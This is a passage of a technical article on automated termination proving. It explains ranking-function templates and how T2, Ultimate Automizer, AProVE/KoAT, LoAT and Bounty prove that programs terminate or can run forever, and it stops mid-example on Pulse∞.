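The pair (−y, x) turns this into a proof for all starting values. The first function, −y, falls by 1 on every pass, so it is negative after finitely many passes. From then on y ≥ 1, so x falls by at least 1 on every pass, and x must be positive for another pass to begin. It doesn't matter how high x climbed before then, because it climbed for only finitely many passes.

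Such a list f₁, …, fₖ is a multiphase ranking function. Every pass through the loop must be in some phase i, where fᵢ ≥ 0 and each of f₁, …, fᵢ falls by at least 1. Earlier functions keep falling after their phases end, so the loop can't return to a finished phase.

For a loop without branches, a multiphase function also guarantees that the number of passes grows at most linearly with the size of the starting values. When x starts at 3 and y at −1000, for example, x climbs to 500,503, but the loop ends after 2,002 passes.

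### Nested loops and dictionary order

Nested loops often need another kind of list. In this example, `input()` can return any integer:

```c
while (i > 0) {
    j = input();
    while (j > 0) j = j - 1;
    i = i - 1;
}
```

The outer loop counts i down, but each outer pass gives j a new and possibly huge value. Suppose i starts at 2 and the inputs are 1 and then 3. At the inner loop's test, the pair (i, j) takes the values

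(2, 1), (2, 0), (1, 3), (1, 2), (1, 1), (1, 0).

Each pair comes before the previous one in dictionary order, even when j jumps from 0 to 3, because a smaller i takes precedence over any change in j.

This makes (i, j) a lexicographic ranking function. For a list f₁, …, fₖ to be one, every step must have some position m where fₘ is non-negative and falls by at least 1, while none of the functions before it rises. The functions after it can change in any way. The inner loop can lower j only finitely many times between two falls of i, and i can fall only finitely many times.

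A multiphase list of linear functions can't prove that this program terminates. Its first function would have to decrease on every step, including those where j gets an arbitrary value from `input()`, so it couldn't depend on j. But then it wouldn't decrease during the inner loop, which changes only j. *On Multiphase-Linear Ranking Functions* (2017) explains that a lexicographic function can also have phases of a kind, but that the program may alternate between them any number of times.

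A prover can build a lexicographic list one function at a time. It first looks for a linear function that never rises and is a ranking function for at least one kind of step. In the example, i works because it falls on the outer steps and stays the same on the inner ones. The prover then sets the outer steps aside and repeats the search on the inner steps, where it finds j. The list is complete when no steps remain.

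*Complexity of Bradley-Manna-Sipma Lexicographic Ranking Functions* (Ben-Amram and Genaim, 2015) analyzes lists of this kind. A complete search takes polynomial time over the rationals, but deciding whether such a list exists is coNP-complete over the integers. Finding the shortest list is harder, because a poor first choice can make the list longer than necessary. Even deciding whether two functions are enough is NP-complete over the rationals.

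### A catalogue of templates

*Ranking Templates for Linear Loops*, by Jan Leike and Matthias Heizmann, collects these forms as a catalogue of templates. Each template is a set of conditions with unknown coefficients, and any coefficients that satisfy the conditions prove that the loop terminates.

| Template | How the functions work together | A loop that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Multiphase | They take turns in falling | The x, y loop above |
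| Nested | They take turns, and each one limits how fast the next can rise | The x, y loop above |
| Lexicographic | A function may rise only if an earlier one falls | An inner loop whose counter restarts |
| Piecewise | A different function applies in each region of the state space | Each pass lowers the smaller of p and q by 1 and gives the other any value |
| Parallel | None ever rises, and at least one falls on each pass | Each pass does one unit of work on task a or task b |

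Under the earlier definition of a lexicographic function, (−y, x) also qualifies for the x, y loop, because −y never rises. The catalogue's lexicographic template is stricter because it requires every function in the list to stay positive throughout. This rules out (−y, x), and Leike and Heizmann note that the loop has no lexicographic function in their sense.

Templates can also be combined. In one of their examples, a loop counts y down, then subtracts x from q, adds 1 to x and gives y an arbitrary new value. If x starts negative, q rises at first and falls only once x is positive. The proof is a lexicographic list with two entries. The first is a two-phase function made up of 1 − x and q, and the second is y.

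Richer templates are harder to solve because many of their conditions contain alternatives. For example, a two-phase function must satisfy "either f₁ is still positive, or f₂ falls". To prove this, the prover assumes that f₁ is not positive and tries to derive that f₂ falls. The assumption adds an inequality with unknown coefficients, so the derivation multiplies one unknown by another, as it does with the invariant template.

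(The conditions also mix ≤ with <, which the usual form of Farkas' lemma doesn't allow. Leike and Heizmann use a generalization of it, Motzkin's transposition theorem.)

An SMT solver can try to solve the resulting nonlinear constraints. Over the real numbers, an algorithm can always determine whether they have a solution, but it may take exponential time. The size of the template also affects how hard the constraints are to solve. With ten functions, the nested template has 12 conditions, while the parallel template has 1,044 when written in the standard form Leike and Heizmann use to compare them.

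The nested template avoids the products. For two functions, and with a fall of at least 1, its conditions are

- f₁ − f₁′ ≥ 1
- f₂′ ≤ f₂ + f₁ − 1
- f₂ ≥ 0

where a prime again marks the value after the pass. While f₁ is large, f₂ may rise, but once f₁ is 0 or less, f₂ must fall by at least 1. For the x, y loop, f₁ = 1 − y and f₂ = x satisfy all three. None of the conditions contains an "or", so Farkas' lemma leads to linear constraints again.

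*On Multiphase-Linear Ranking Functions* proves that if a loop with rational variables and no branches has a multiphase function with k phases, it also has a nested one with k functions. For a given k, a prover can therefore use this simpler template to decide in polynomial time whether such a loop has a multiphase function with k phases.

Nested functions can also prove termination for loops that are hard to analyze by hand. In another of Leike and Heizmann's examples, each pass adds a − 1 to q and rotates the vector (a, b) by about 53 degrees, and the loop continues while q > 0. The variable q rises and falls, but over many passes the contributions of a cancel out and the −1 remains. Their method automatically found a nested function with three parts. The first part, 2q + a − 2b, falls by exactly 2 on every pass.

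In practice, a prover tries templates of various sizes from a fixed pool and stops at the first one that gives a solution. It makes sense to try the linear and nested templates first because they take the least computation. For programs with many loops, the main tools break the proof into smaller problems that this search can handle.

### What a failed search means

If the constraints for a template have no solution, no ranking function of that form exists under the invariants the prover used. The loop may still terminate, as the x, y loop does.

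Some loops defeat multiphase templates of every size. *Ranking Templates for Linear Loops* gives this one:

```
while (x >= y && y >= 1) { x = 2*x;  y = 3*y; }
```

Both variables grow, but y grows faster and eventually overtakes x. Starting from x = 10 and y = 1, the loop produces the pairs (20, 3), (40, 9), (80, 27), (160, 81), (320, 243) and (640, 729), then stops. If the loop condition also required x ≤ 4y, a function with three phases would exist. With x ≤ 1024y, the proof needs eleven phases. Without such a limit, no number of phases is enough, so a prover that kept adding phases would never finish.

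The invariants can cause the failure instead. *Ranking Function Synthesis for Linear Lasso Programs* (2014) gives a lexicographic function for a program that computes the greatest common divisor of y₁ and y₂. The function is just (y₂, y₁), but the proof depends on the invariants y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≥ 1.

With nonlinear constraints, the SMT solver may also time out, which leaves open whether the template contains a suitable function.

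In one special case, a failed search does show that a loop can run forever. Ben-Amram and colleagues report that if a loop has no branches, its variables are rational and its condition keeps all of them within fixed limits, then it has either a linear ranking function or a state that a pass through the loop can leave unchanged. The loop `while (x >= 0 && x <= 10) x = 10 - x` has no linear ranking function, and if x starts at 5, every pass leaves it at 5.

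In general, though, the prover can only try a larger template or look for stronger invariants. If these fail too, it returns "unknown". Li and colleagues argue that the approach's main weakness is this dependence on well-chosen templates, and they have a language model propose the ranking function instead.

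## How T2, Ultimate Automizer and AProVE prove whole programs

A loop with branches can take a different path on each pass, and a ranking function that works for one path may fail on another. This small loop comes from Cook, See and Zuleger (2013), in *Ramsey vs. Lexicographic Termination Proving*. As before, `*` stands for an arbitrary value, and the variables are mathematical integers:

```c
while (x > 0 && y > 0) {
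    if (*) x = x - 1;              /* branch A */
    else { x = *;  y = y - 1; }    /* branch B */
}
```

The loop always stops. Branch B lowers y, so it can run only finitely many times, and between two uses of B, branch A can lower x only finitely many times.

Yet no single numerical ranking function, linear or otherwise, can prove this. If such a function has the value v in some state, the loop makes at most v + 1 passes from there. But from x = 1 and y = 2, branch B can set x to an arbitrarily large number, and branch A can then run that many times, so whatever v is, some run makes more than v + 1 passes.

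Each branch is easy on its own: x is a ranking function for A, and y is one for B. The hard part is covering runs that mix them. Nested loops raise the same difficulty, because a run can mix inner and outer passes. Provers combine such partial arguments in three main ways:

| Method | What the prover must show for this loop | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Over any stretch of one or more passes, x or y ends lower than it started | Terminator |
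| Order | On each single pass, y falls, or x falls and y does not rise | T2, and AProVE through KoAT |
| Division of paths | Every infinite path either takes only A from some point on, or takes B infinitely often | Ultimate Automizer |

### Terminator and transition invariants

The theory behind the union method comes from *Transition Invariants* (Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2004). A transition invariant is any set of state pairs that includes every pair (s, s′) where the program can reach s and then get from s to s′ in one or more steps.

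A set of pairs is well-founded if it allows no infinite chain of states in which each state and the next form a pair in the set. Podelski and Rybalchenko proved that a program terminates exactly when it has a transition invariant made up of finitely many well-founded sets. For the loop above, two sets are enough, with primes marking the values at the end of a stretch:

- x ≥ 0 and x′ < x
- y ≥ 0 and y′ < y

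Any stretch that includes branch B ends with a lower y, and any stretch that uses only A ends with a lower x.

Checking single passes would not be enough. Suppose A lowered x by 1 and raised y by 1, while B did the reverse. Every pass would lower one of the variables, but the loop could alternate between (5, 5) and (4, 6) forever. A check of longer stretches finds the problem, because neither variable is lower after two such passes.

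The proof that the longer check is sufficient uses Ramsey's theorem. Suppose the original loop had an infinite run s₀, s₁, s₂, … Label each pair of states in the run "x" if x is lower in the later state, and "y" otherwise. By Ramsey's theorem, if you label all pairs from an infinite collection with finitely many labels, some infinite subcollection has the same label on all its pairs. If that label is "x", then x falls from each state in the subcollection to the next, infinitely many times, without going below 0. That is impossible, and the same reasoning applies to "y", so the infinite run cannot exist.

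*An Application of Ramsey's Theorem to Proving Programs Terminate* (Gasarch, 2011) explains this argument for readers who know neither field and lists three tools that use it. The best known is Terminator, a prover from Microsoft Research.

Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2006), in *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, describe how Terminator builds the union step by step. It relies on a safety checker, a tool that tries to prove that a program can never reach a given error. Terminator turns the termination question into a question for this checker by adding code to the program:

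```c
saved = 0;
while (x > 0 && y > 0) {
    if (saved)
        assert((x < x0 && x0 >= 0) || (y < y0 && y0 >= 0));
    else if (*) { saved = 1;  x0 = x;  y0 = y; }

    if (*) x = x - 1;
    else { x = *;  y = y - 1; }
}
```

The new code saves the values of x and y at an arbitrary moment and compares the saved values with the current ones at every later pass. If the assertion can never fail, the union covers every stretch.

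Terminator begins with an empty union, so the assertion is initially just `false`. One possible sequence for this loop is:

1. The safety checker finds a failing run that goes once through branch A. This gives a lasso, a straight run of statements followed by one loop without branches. Terminator finds the ranking function x for the lasso and adds it to the union.
2. The checker finds a run through branch B that raises x. Terminator finds y for this lasso and adds it.
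3. The checker proves that the assertion cannot fail, and Terminator returns "terminates".

Finding a ranking function for each lasso is the single-loop problem, which can be solved with Farkas' lemma. A poor choice does little harm, because extra functions in the union do not invalidate the proof. The safety check is the slowest step, as it has to cover stretches of any length. It took almost all of Terminator's time in the 2006 experiments.

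Those experiments covered 23 Windows device drivers with up to 35,000 lines of code. Terminator tried to prove that each driver's dispatch routines, which the operating system calls to handle requests, always return. It found eight bugs that Windows developers confirmed, but it also reported 65 false ones. It reported nothing for seven drivers. Running times ranged from five seconds to 44 hours.

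One of the real bugs was in a serial port driver. Its loop read data until a counter reached the size of a buffer, and each pass increased the counter by the number of bytes that another driver reported. If that driver kept reporting success but zero bytes, the counter stayed the same and the loop never ended. Terminator's counterexample had 2,531 steps.

Most of the false reports came from loops over linked lists, for which Terminator had no suitable ranking functions. Others came from bit operations. When Terminator found no ranking function for a lasso, it reported a possible infinite run. A current prover would return "unknown" unless it could prove that the run exists. A grader that treated Terminator's reports as failures would have been wrong about eight times for each real bug.

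### T2 puts the functions in order

T2, Terminator's successor, can avoid checking long stretches. Cook, See and Zuleger changed the method to search for a lexicographic ranking function. For the example, this is (y, x), and the condition on a single pass is

(y ≥ 0 and y′ < y)  or  (y′ ≤ y and x ≥ 0 and x′ < x).

T2 adds only y′ ≤ y to Terminator's condition. A decrease in x now counts as progress only when y does not rise, so checking single passes is enough. T2's instrumented program can therefore exit right after the first assertion.

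In return, T2 has to find ranking functions that work in a single order. It keeps every cycle that the safety checker has returned as a counterexample. When the checker returns a new one, T2 tries it at each position in the current order and solves for all the ranking functions again.

Suppose T2 already has x for branch A, and the checker returns branch B. If A comes first in the order, its function must fall on A without rising on B. A linear function that falls on A must depend on x, and B can set x to any value, so this order fails. If B comes first, y falls on B and stays the same on A, and x falls on A, which gives (y, x).

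T2 needs to solve for all the functions again because an early choice can fail later. Cook, See and Zuleger show this by adding a third variable d to the example. The loop also requires d > 0, branch A gives d an arbitrary value, and branch B lowers d by 1. If T2 processes B first, it may choose d as the ranking function. Once it processes A, no order that includes d works, but T2 can replace d with y.

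The order can also lead to a dead end. Ten cycles have 3,628,800 possible orders, too many to try each time, so T2 tries only the positions for the new cycle. It chooses one that works and keeps the others to go back to if it gets stuck later.

In a test on 390 programs with a limit of 300 seconds each, the union method timed out on 68 and the lexicographic method on 42.

Some loops do fit the union method better. This one moves x towards zero from either side:

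```c
while (x != 0) { if (x > 0) x = x - 1; else x = x + 1; }
```

The union of x and −x proves that the loop stops. No linear lexicographic ranking function can prove this, because every pass lowers either x or −x and raises the other. T2 can work around this by adding a variable that records which branch the first pass took. It then uses x for runs that started above zero and −x for runs that started below zero.

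T2 doesn't need the full procedure for most loops. Brockschmidt and colleagues report that a preliminary step proved that about 80% of the loops in their benchmarks terminate, including simple counting loops, without using any invariants. For the rest, the safety checker finds the necessary invariants while it checks the assertion.

T2 returns "unknown" when it can't fit a counterexample cycle into any of its remaining orders and can't prove that the program can repeat the cycle forever. It can also run out of time during a safety check. In that case the ranking functions may already be right, but T2 has not found the invariants that prove it.

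T2's last release was on 30 May 2017, but it is still competitive on integer transition systems, which its developers built it to handle. In a 2026 comparison in *KoAT*, it settled more of them than any of the six other tools.

### Ultimate Automizer subtracts what it has proved

Ultimate Automizer treats a program as a collection of paths. In *Termination Analysis by Learning Terminating Programs*, Heizmann, Hoenicke and Podelski (2014) represent each statement as a letter and each infinite path through the code as an infinite word. The example has one letter per branch, so its infinite words are all the infinite sequences of A and B. The program terminates if no execution can follow any of these words forever.

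The proof takes two rounds:

1. Ultimate picks the lasso AAAA… and finds the ranking function x. The same argument works for every path that takes only A from some point on, whatever happened before. Ultimate removes all of these paths from the program.
2. Every remaining path takes B infinitely often. Ultimate picks BBBB… and finds y. Branch A doesn't change y, so this argument covers every path with infinitely many Bs. Ultimate removes these too, and nothing is left.

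The method is practical because it generalises the proof for one lasso to a whole set of paths, whereas removing one path at a time might never end. To generalise a proof, Ultimate adds a variable that stores the ranking function's value at the last visit to a marked point in the loop. It also attaches to each point a fact that holds there. In the proof for BBBB…, the fact just after the loop test is that y is no greater than its stored value.

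Ultimate then checks which other statements preserve these facts. The statement `x = x - 1` from branch A does not change y, so Ultimate can add it at that point and the proof still holds. An SMT solver can check each addition separately. Ultimate also merges points that have the same fact. The result is an automaton, a small graph that accepts exactly the paths the proof covers.

Each of these proofs is valid independently of the others. T2 can use y to prove something about the loop only by placing it before x in its list, so a new cycle can force T2 to revise the whole list. In Ultimate, a poor choice may require only another round. Heizmann (2013) turned the version with the extra variable d into a test program for Ultimate. If Ultimate chose d for BBBB…, the proof would cover only paths that eventually repeat B forever, because A can raise d. The next lasso could be ABABAB…, and a proof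 using y would then cover all the remaining paths.

Ultimate also has to handle paths in the code that no execution can follow, such as one that sets x to 1 and then passes a test for x < 0. It counts such a path as terminating and can remove every path that starts with the same contradiction. In the 2014 experiments, 141 of the 156 proofs for one 294-line program used only a trivial ranking function.

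#### The cost of subtraction

The automata in this method are Büchi automata, which read infinite words and accept those that can take them through a marked state infinitely often. To remove the proved paths, Ultimate needs the automaton's complement, a second automaton that accepts exactly the words the original rejects. The number of states grows fastest in this step. The complement of an automaton with n states can need on the order of 2^(n log n) states.

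Chen, Heizmann and colleagues (2018), in *Advanced Automata-Based Algorithms for Program Termination Checking*, reduce this cost by trying simpler kinds of automata first:

| Automaton built from the proof | Space needed for the complement |
|---|---|
| Finite-trace: a contradiction in the opening part rules out every continuation | constant |
| Deterministic: each statement leads to only one next state | proportional to n |
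| Semideterministic: deterministic once it reaches a marked state | 2^O(n) |
| General | 2^O(n log n) |

Ignoring constant factors in the exponents, ten states become about a thousand in the semideterministic case and ten billion in the general case. Ultimate uses a more general kind of automaton only if the simpler one does not include the lasso it was built from. The researchers found that it rarely needed the general kind.

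The running time depends more on how the paths branch and mix than on the length of the code. In the 2014 experiments, before this improvement, a 727-line program took 124 seconds, including 111 for the automata comparison, while a 3,229-line program took 28 seconds.

Heizmann and colleagues proved that every terminating program splits into finitely many sets of paths that each have a ranking function, but Ultimate may not find those functions. It returns "unknown" if it reaches even a single lasso for which it can find neither a ranking function nor a proof that the lasso can run forever, even if it has already dealt with every other path. It can also run out of time or memory while building a complement, or keep finding new lassos until the time limit.

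When a lasso causes an "unknown", it also identifies a particular path through the code. Subtracting the finished proofs leaves a smaller program that contains only the unproved paths. Heizmann and colleagues suggest that a person could examine this smaller program, or that a monitor could watch for those paths while the original program runs.

Unlike T2, Ultimate Automizer remains under active development. It won the overall ranking at SV-COMP in 2026, according to Ultimate's project page.

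### AProVE separates memory from arithmetic

AProVE does much of its work before it looks for any ranking function. It first builds the graph of symbolic states that replaces pointers and lists with integers. Any infinite run must eventually stay inside one strongly connected component, a part of the graph where every state can reach every other. AProVE finds these components and turns each into a transition system that it can analyse separately.

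The example loop gives one component with two transitions:

- A: x > 0 and y > 0 and x′ = x − 1 and y′ = y
- B: x > 0 and y > 0 and y′ = y − 1

B puts no condition on x′, so x can take any value afterwards.

In 2023, Emrich and colleagues described a version of AProVE that used its own methods to prove termination and T2 to find infinite runs. The current version for C passes the transition systems to KoAT, which looks for a termination proof, and to LoAT, which tries to prove that the program can run forever.

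KoAT builds a lexicographic proof one function at a time, as in the earlier nested-loop example. It finds y for B, sets B aside and then finds x for A. T2's proof has the same functions in the same order, but KoAT finds them without running a safety checker or collecting counterexamples.

KoAT therefore needs its invariants in advance. The Apron library computes linear inequalities that hold at each point in the program, and KoAT adds them to the transitions' conditions. This is quick, but if the inequalities omit a fact the proof depends on, KoAT has no failed assertion to help it find that fact.

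Sometimes KoAT can make a proof easier by rewriting the program. Take this loop:

```c
while (x > 0) { if (y < z) y = y + x; else x = x - 1; }
```

While y is below z, each pass raises y. Once y reaches z, the loop only lowers x, so it never returns to the first branch. KoAT detects this and splits the loop into two that run one after the other. The first loop has the ranking function z − y, and the second has x. This technique, control-flow refinement, removes the need to combine the two functions.

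AProVE reuses its analyses of functions, which lets it handle recursion and also saves work when a large program calls the same function in many places. If a function has no branches, AProVE instead executes it symbolically as part of the caller.

AProVE may return "unknown" because of problems at different stages. While building the graph, it may reach an unsupported instruction or a memory access that it can't prove valid, or it may run out of time. If it completes the graph, KoAT may fail to find a function for some transition, while LoAT finds either no infinite run or one that AProVE can't rely on because the graph is approximate.

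### Bounds on running time

A "terminates" verdict doesn't bound running time, but some of the ranking functions used to prove termination limit the number of passes through a loop. KoAT's original purpose was to combine such limits into a bound for a whole program.

The example loop has no bound at all, because branch B can set x to any value. KoAT can still prove that it stops, since it needs limits on the sizes of variables only for running times. Now suppose branch B sets x to a fixed non-negative input n:

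```c
while (x > 0 && y > 0) {
    if (*) x = x - 1;
    else { x = n;  y = y - 1; }
}
```

For positive starting values of x and y, the calculation goes as follows:

- Branch B runs at most y times.
- Before the first use of B, branch A runs at most x times.
- After each use of B, branch A runs at most n times.

In total, the loop makes at most x + y·n + y passes. With x = 3, y = 2 and n = 10, this bound is 25, which is valid but almost twice the longest possible run of 13 passes. The loop stops as soon as y reaches 0, so branch A never makes the last ten passes that the bound counts.

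KoAT applies the same reasoning to programs with many loops. It multiplies the number of times the program can enter a part by the greatest number of steps that part can take each time. The second number depends on how large the variables are on entry, so KoAT also computes bounds on their sizes. Those bounds can depend in turn on the number of steps. If a variable grows by 2 on every pass through a loop, for example, KoAT can bound its size only after bounding the number of passes. KoAT therefore alternates between the two calculations until every bound is finite or it can make no more progress.

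Not all of these bounds come from ranking functions. *KoAT* gives an example with this inner loop:

```c
while (u > v && v > 0) { u = 2*u;  v = 3*v; }
```

This is essentially the same loop for which multiphase ranking functions of every size failed. KoAT instead calculates the values after k passes directly, as 2^k·u and 3^k·v, and works out when the condition must fail, which gives at most log₂(u) + 2 passes.

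In the full example, an outer loop counts w down to 0. Each time around, it starts the inner loop with u set to the current w and v set to 1. Since u is never larger than the initial w, the inner loop makes at most w·(log₂(w) + 2) passes in total. For w = 5, this bound is about 21.6, and the program makes 13 passes.

*Targeting Completeness* (Lommen, Meyer and Giesl, 2024) shows that this direct calculation always succeeds for certain classes of loops. KoAT tries multiphase ranking functions first because they are quicker to find.

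In the 2026 evaluation, KoAT found a finite bound for 548 of 838 transition systems, with a one-minute limit per system. For 402 of them, the bound was constant, logarithmic or linear in the size of the starting values. An older tool, CoFloCo, found finite bounds for 457.

Recursive code is harder to analyze. *Modular Automatic Complexity Analysis of Recursive Integer Programs* (Lommen and Giesl, 2025) extends KoAT to recursive functions, but the extension succeeds only if a linear ranking function decreases with each recursive call. It also can't find precise bounds for recursive algorithms that take logarithmic time, such as binary search.

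A grader could use these bounds to catch code that terminates far too late, but it would need to look at the actual formula, because a loop that counts to 2^60 has a constant bound and so falls in the fastest class by growth rate alone. An upper bound can't prove that a program is slow, because the true number of steps may be much lower. Proving that requires a lower bound, which LoAT can sometimes provide. If the two bounds grow at the same rate, they establish how the worst-case number of steps grows with the input. Converting steps into seconds still requires knowing how long each step takes.

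## Proving that a program can run forever

As earlier examples showed, a prover can fail to prove termination even when a loop always stops. Cook, Fuhs and colleagues (2014) write in *Disproving Termination with Overapproximation* that a failed attempt alone "means nothing". A grader that failed every unproved program would reject correct code. To fail a program with confidence, a grader needs a tool that proves the program can run forever.

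### Recurrent sets

This binary search looks for the first element of a sorted array that is at least `key`. It contains a common off-by-one mistake:

```c
int lo = 0, hi = n;
while (lo < hi) {
    int mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
    if (a[mid] < key) lo = mid;    /* should be mid + 1 */
    else hi = mid;
}
```

Suppose the array holds 3 and 8, and the key is 5. At the loop test, the pair (lo, hi) takes the values

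(0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, 1), …

The search gets stuck because mid is 0, a[0] is less than 5, and the loop sets lo to 0 again.

The same thing happens in every state where hi = lo + 1 and a[lo] < key. The loop condition holds, mid equals lo, and the pass leaves both variables unchanged. These states form a recurrent set, which has two properties:

- The program can reach at least one state in the set.
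- From every state in the set, the program can take a step to a state in the set.

A program that enters a recurrent set can stay there forever. Conversely, the states of any infinite run form a recurrent set, because each one leads to the next. So a program can run forever exactly when it has a recurrent set. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues based a prover called TNT on this result in *Proving non-termination* (2008).

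The states in a recurrent set don't have to repeat. In the faulty loop `while (n != i) i = i + 2`, the condition i > n describes a recurrent set over the mathematical integers. If i is greater than n, the loop continues and i moves further from n. With n = 7, the program enters this set when i reaches 8.

An SMT solver can check the set by looking for a pass through the loop that leaves it. Such a pass would need values with i > n, i′ = i + 2 and i′ ≤ n, and none exist. A prover can also find the set much as it finds a ranking function, by starting from a template such as p·i + q·n ≥ r and solving for the coefficients. TNT listed possible lassos through the program and then tried to prove that each one could repeat forever.

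Which set works depends on the arithmetic. If i and n are unsigned 32-bit integers, i eventually wraps around to 0, so i > n doesn't stay true. The condition "i is even and n is odd" stays true with or without wraparound, because adding 2 to an even number always gives an even number, but a template made of linear inequalities can't express it.

Bakhirkin and Piterman point out in *Finding Recurrent Sets with Backward Analysis and Trace Partitioning* that the prover also has to show that the program can reach the recurrent set. The earlier function h, which adds y to x until x reaches 10, has a recurrent set with y = 0. But its caller f never passes 0 for y, so a program that starts from f still terminates.

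Like a stub for a library call, an approximation can add infinite runs that the real program doesn't have. Cook and colleagues give the loop

```c
while (x > 0) x = x - z*z - 1;
```

which always stops because x falls by at least 1 on every pass. If a prover avoids the multiplication by giving x an arbitrary value, the simplified loop can run forever.

One solution is to look for a closed recurrent set, which is a set of states that no step can leave. If every run of the simplified program from some starting state is infinite, then every run of the original program from that state is infinite too, because the simplified program includes all of the original's runs. The simplified program must also stop wherever the original does. Anant, a tool that uses this method, found infinite runs in 25 of 29 programs with nonlinear arithmetic, while Julia found them in four and AProVE in none.

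### Searching for a repeated state

The simplest evidence of an infinite run is a state that occurs twice. If the program can return to an earlier state, it can keep doing so forever, provided any inputs it reads along the way repeat as well.

Metta, Karmarkar and colleagues (2024), in *A shallow dive into the depths of non-termination checking for C programs*, turn this idea into a method called Bounty, which they implemented in the prover PROTON. One of their examples contains a loop that counts to 10 but resets i to −1 whenever i is 2. Simplified, the program with Bounty's added code looks like this, where `*` again stands for an arbitrary choice:

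```c
stored = 0;
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) {
    if (stored) assert(i != old_i);
    if (*) { old_i = i;  stored = 1; }

    if (i == 2) i = -1;
}
```

The added code saves the state at the start of an arbitrary pass through the loop and asserts that this state never recurs. Here the state is only i, but in general the code saves and compares all the variables that matter to the loop. If Bounty's assertion fails, that proves the program can run forever. Terminator also saves a state, but when its assertion fails, Terminator may only need another ranking function.

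Bounty passes the new program to a bounded model checker, a tool that replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and uses a solver to check whether an assertion can fail. In the example, the value of i at the start of each pass is 0, 1, 2, 0 and so on, so the checker needs at least four copies to show a repeat. The solver can then save i = 0 on the first pass and find it again on the fourth, which makes the assertion fail.

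Metta and colleagues tried bounds of 2, 3, 4, 10, 12, 20, 40, 100 and 1,000 copies on 875 programs labelled as nonterminating:

| Tool | Infinite runs found | Time limit per program |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | 801 | 7 minutes |
| 2LS | 713 | 15 minutes |
| CPAchecker | 656 | 15 minutes |
| Ultimate Automizer | 577 | 15 minutes |

Bounty found 651 of its 801 infinite runs with at most three copies of the loop body, so the repeats usually came early. ESBMC's documentation suggests a low limit for its own search for the same reason.

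The 875 programs include 44 based on real bugs in open-source software, and Bounty found infinite runs in 37 of them. The set also includes ten based on published security vulnerabilities. Bounty found infinite runs in eight of these, and the researchers examined the other two and found that both terminate. Because nearly all the test programs can run forever, the experiment provides little evidence about how often Bounty would wrongly fail correct code.

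Bounty could not handle 29 programs because they used features such as recursion, arrays or pointers to structures. The binary search above uses an array, so this version of Bounty would not have caught its bug, even though the state repeats after a single pass.

The other main weakness is that the search misses repeats that come too late. With unsigned 32-bit integers, the `n != i` loop takes 2,147,483,648 passes to bring i back to 0. The unsigned countdown that PROTON wrongly judged to terminate, in the tests by Fathi and colleagues, also repeats too late, because a 32-bit counter needs about 4.3 billion passes to return to its starting value. If the search finds no repeat up to 1,000 copies, the program may still run forever, so PROTON's "terminates" verdicts need a separate justification.

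### Runs in which a variable keeps growing

If a program uses mathematical integers, a run in which a variable grows forever never repeats a state, so searching for a repeated state won't find it. LoAT, the tool AProVE uses to look for infinite runs in C programs, can find many of these runs.

Frohn and Giesl (2022), in *Proving Non-Termination and Lower Runtime Bounds with LoAT (System Description)*, illustrate its method with a loop equivalent to this one:

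```c
while (p > 0 && r > 0 && s > -1) {
    r = r + q;  q = q + p;  p = 1;  s = -s;
}
```

LoAT looks for a reason why each part of the loop condition can hold forever:

| Part | Why it can keep holding | What LoAT requires |
|---|---|---|
| p > 0 | Every pass sets p to 1 | p > 0 |
| r > 0 | q rises on every pass, so once r stops falling, it never falls again | r > 0 and q ≥ 0 |
| s > −1 | s changes sign on every pass, but 0 stays 0 | s = 0 |

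Together, the requirements in the last column describe a recurrent set. For example, if p = r = 1 and q = s = 0, then r and q grow forever. The set leaves out some infinite runs in which q starts below zero, but one infinite run is enough to prove that the program can run forever.

LoAT also has to reach the faulty loop, which may come after other loops that finish normally. Consider this program, in which the second loop should subtract 1:

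```c
i = 0;
while (i < n) i = i + 1;
while (i > 5000) i = i + 1;
```

The second loop runs forever only if n is at least 5,001. A bounded model checker would need more than 5,000 copies of the first loop's body to reach the infinite run. LoAT replaces the first loop with a single step that adds m to i, where m can be any positive integer with i + m ≤ n. A solver can then choose m = n = 5,001, which takes the program to the recurrent set i > 5,000.

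This replacement is called loop acceleration. *Proving Non-Termination via Loop Acceleration* (Frohn and Giesl, 2019) was the first paper to use it to find infinite runs. In Frohn and Giesl's 2022 test on 1,222 integer transition systems, LoAT proved that 493 could run forever, compared with 438 for T2 and 419 and 399 for two other tools. LoAT's median time was 0.2 seconds.

Ultimate Automizer can describe a growing run explicitly, using a method from Leike and Heizmann (2016), in *Geometric Nontermination Arguments*. Take the loop

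```c
while (a >= 1) a = 3*a + 1;
```

From a = 2, the values are 2, 7, 22, 67 and so on. They rise by 5, then 15, then 45, tripling each time. The starting value 2, the first rise 5 and the factor 3 therefore describe the infinite run. Ultimate treats such numbers as unknowns and uses an SMT solver to find values that satisfy a finite list of conditions. These conditions ensure that the first pass is possible and that the loop can keep moving in the same direction. If variables grow at different rates, the description uses several directions, each with its own factor.

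The factor can also be less than 1. In the earlier halving loop over the real numbers, x goes from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4, so the first change is −1/2 and the factor is 1/2. This proves that the loop never ends, even though x never grows or repeats.

Leike and Heizmann tested the method on 631 programs from SV-COMP 2016 and compared it with a simpler search in Ultimate, which looks only for a state that a pass through the loop leaves unchanged. The method solved 47 programs that the simpler search could not, but missed two that the simpler search solved. The solver needed 2,349 seconds in total for the method, compared with 56 for the simpler search.

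All these arguments follow a lasso or a single loop, but some infinite runs never settle into a repeating path. For example, a program might run an inner loop once, then twice, then three times, and so on forever. *Proving Non-termination by Program Reversal* (2021) points out that lassos cannot describe such runs in general. A recurrent set still exists, but the prover has to find it without a repeating path to start from.

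LoAT works with mathematical integers, which don't wrap around. Before a grader fails C code because LoAT proved that it can run forever, the grader should check that the translation from C accounted for wrap-around, as AProVE's translation can.

### Large code bases

Most provers expect a small, complete program. Raad, Vanegue and O'Hearn asked the developers of other tools whether their tools could analyse large projects, and none said yes (*Non-termination Proving at Scale*, 2024). AProVE needs a `main` function, which a library doesn't have, and Ultimate needs all the code in a single file.

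Pulse∞ extends Pulse, a bug finder from Meta. It analyses each function separately, summarises what the function can do, and reuses that summary wherever other code calls the function. It follows only some of the paths through a program. This is enough to prove that an infinite run exists, but not to prove termination, which Pulse∞ doesn't attempt.

For each loop, Pulse∞ looks for a condition that can hold again after another pass. Take this example:

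```c
int x = 1, y = 0;
while (x) y++;
```

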